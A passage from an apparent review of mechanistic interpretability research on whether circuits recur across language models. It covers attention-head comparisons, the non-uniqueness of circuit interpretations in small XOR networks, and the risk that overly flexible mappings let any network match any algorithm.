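These scores do not rule out other ways of computing the answer, and the models did not all work the same way. Pythia-160M does not use one type of head that the larger models use to detect repetition. Copy-suppression heads help the Pythia models but hurt GPT-2 small on this task. The study covers only one family of models trained on the same data, with one training run for each size, so it does not test the effect of the seed.

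Comparisons between model families give less evidence of recurrence. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studied models with about a billion parameters and found that even the type of attention pattern responsible for the answer differs between them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to the same task. The top five were spread over several layers in each Pythia model but were all in layer 0 in two of the three Qwen models. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because groups of Qwen's heads share keys and values, so removing one shared set disables the whole group.

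*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that three models use the same algorithm to learn from examples in a prompt. It separates links in the algorithm that follow from how attention works, which every transformer would have, from links that depend on training. Only the second kind is evidence of recurrence. A link counts as replicated if the same intervention has a clearly nonzero effect in the same direction and a matched control has none. Effect sizes can differ, and they did by up to a factor of three. In Llama and Qwen, two groups of heads matter as sets although each head has little effect alone, so a search for matching heads could easily miss them.

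### Several algorithms can fit one network

If one network fits several algorithms equally well, it is unclear what it would mean for another network to run the same one. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork had an average of 536 consistent interpretations. In a separate search, they tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

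The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Function symmetries do not explain this variety, because all these interpretations describe the same weights. The ambiguity also affects comparisons between networks, since two researchers could describe identical networks with different algorithms and both descriptions would pass the tests.

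One reply, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is that an explanation does not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. A test for recurrence would then ask whether one description predicts the effects of interventions in both networks, without claiming that no other description could. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a circuit that produces a behaviour from finding the only one.

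Stricter tests can also rule out some alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one pathway passes the usual test, but adding interventions on single components leaves only one explanation in this case. A coarser description could treat both pathways as one step.

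The problem may also be less severe in networks that perform more tasks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves many interpretations open. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four functions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

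Even so, different circuits do not always describe the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a model and found different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

### When a description is too loose

A test can also be too permissive, so that every network passes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be any nonlinear function. The activations usually still contain the input in some form, so a flexible enough mapping can calculate the algorithm's variables itself. In experiments, such mappings reached over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

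Allowing only linear mappings makes the test more demanding. Linear mappings still accommodate the symmetries that leave a network's function unchanged, since these symmetries multiply activations by matrices. However, a linear mapping may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. Whatever mappings they allow, researchers can run the same test on an untrained network and with a wrong algorithm. If these controls score nearly as high as the proposed algorithm, its high score is weak evidence that the network implements it.

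The description of an algorithm can also be too vague. Every network that adds correctly "combines information about both inputs", so we learn nothing about how two networks work by finding that both do this. McCracken and colleagues' description is more specific. It predicts sine waves in the neurons and a small number of frequencies, and both predictions could have been false for trained networks. The idea of an approximate coset adds less, because their definition allows any run of three or more neighbouring points on a circle, up to the whole circle. Their conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group is therefore informative only if it comes with predictions as specific as those about sine waves and frequencies.

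*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to compare models without choosing a description of their algorithms. It defines two models as equivalent if they implement the same high-level algorithm, even if that algorithm is unknown, and detects this by measuring how similar their representations are. This removes the risk of fitting a favourite algorithm to both models, but the similarity score needs its own baseline, ideally from networks known to solve the same task in different ways.
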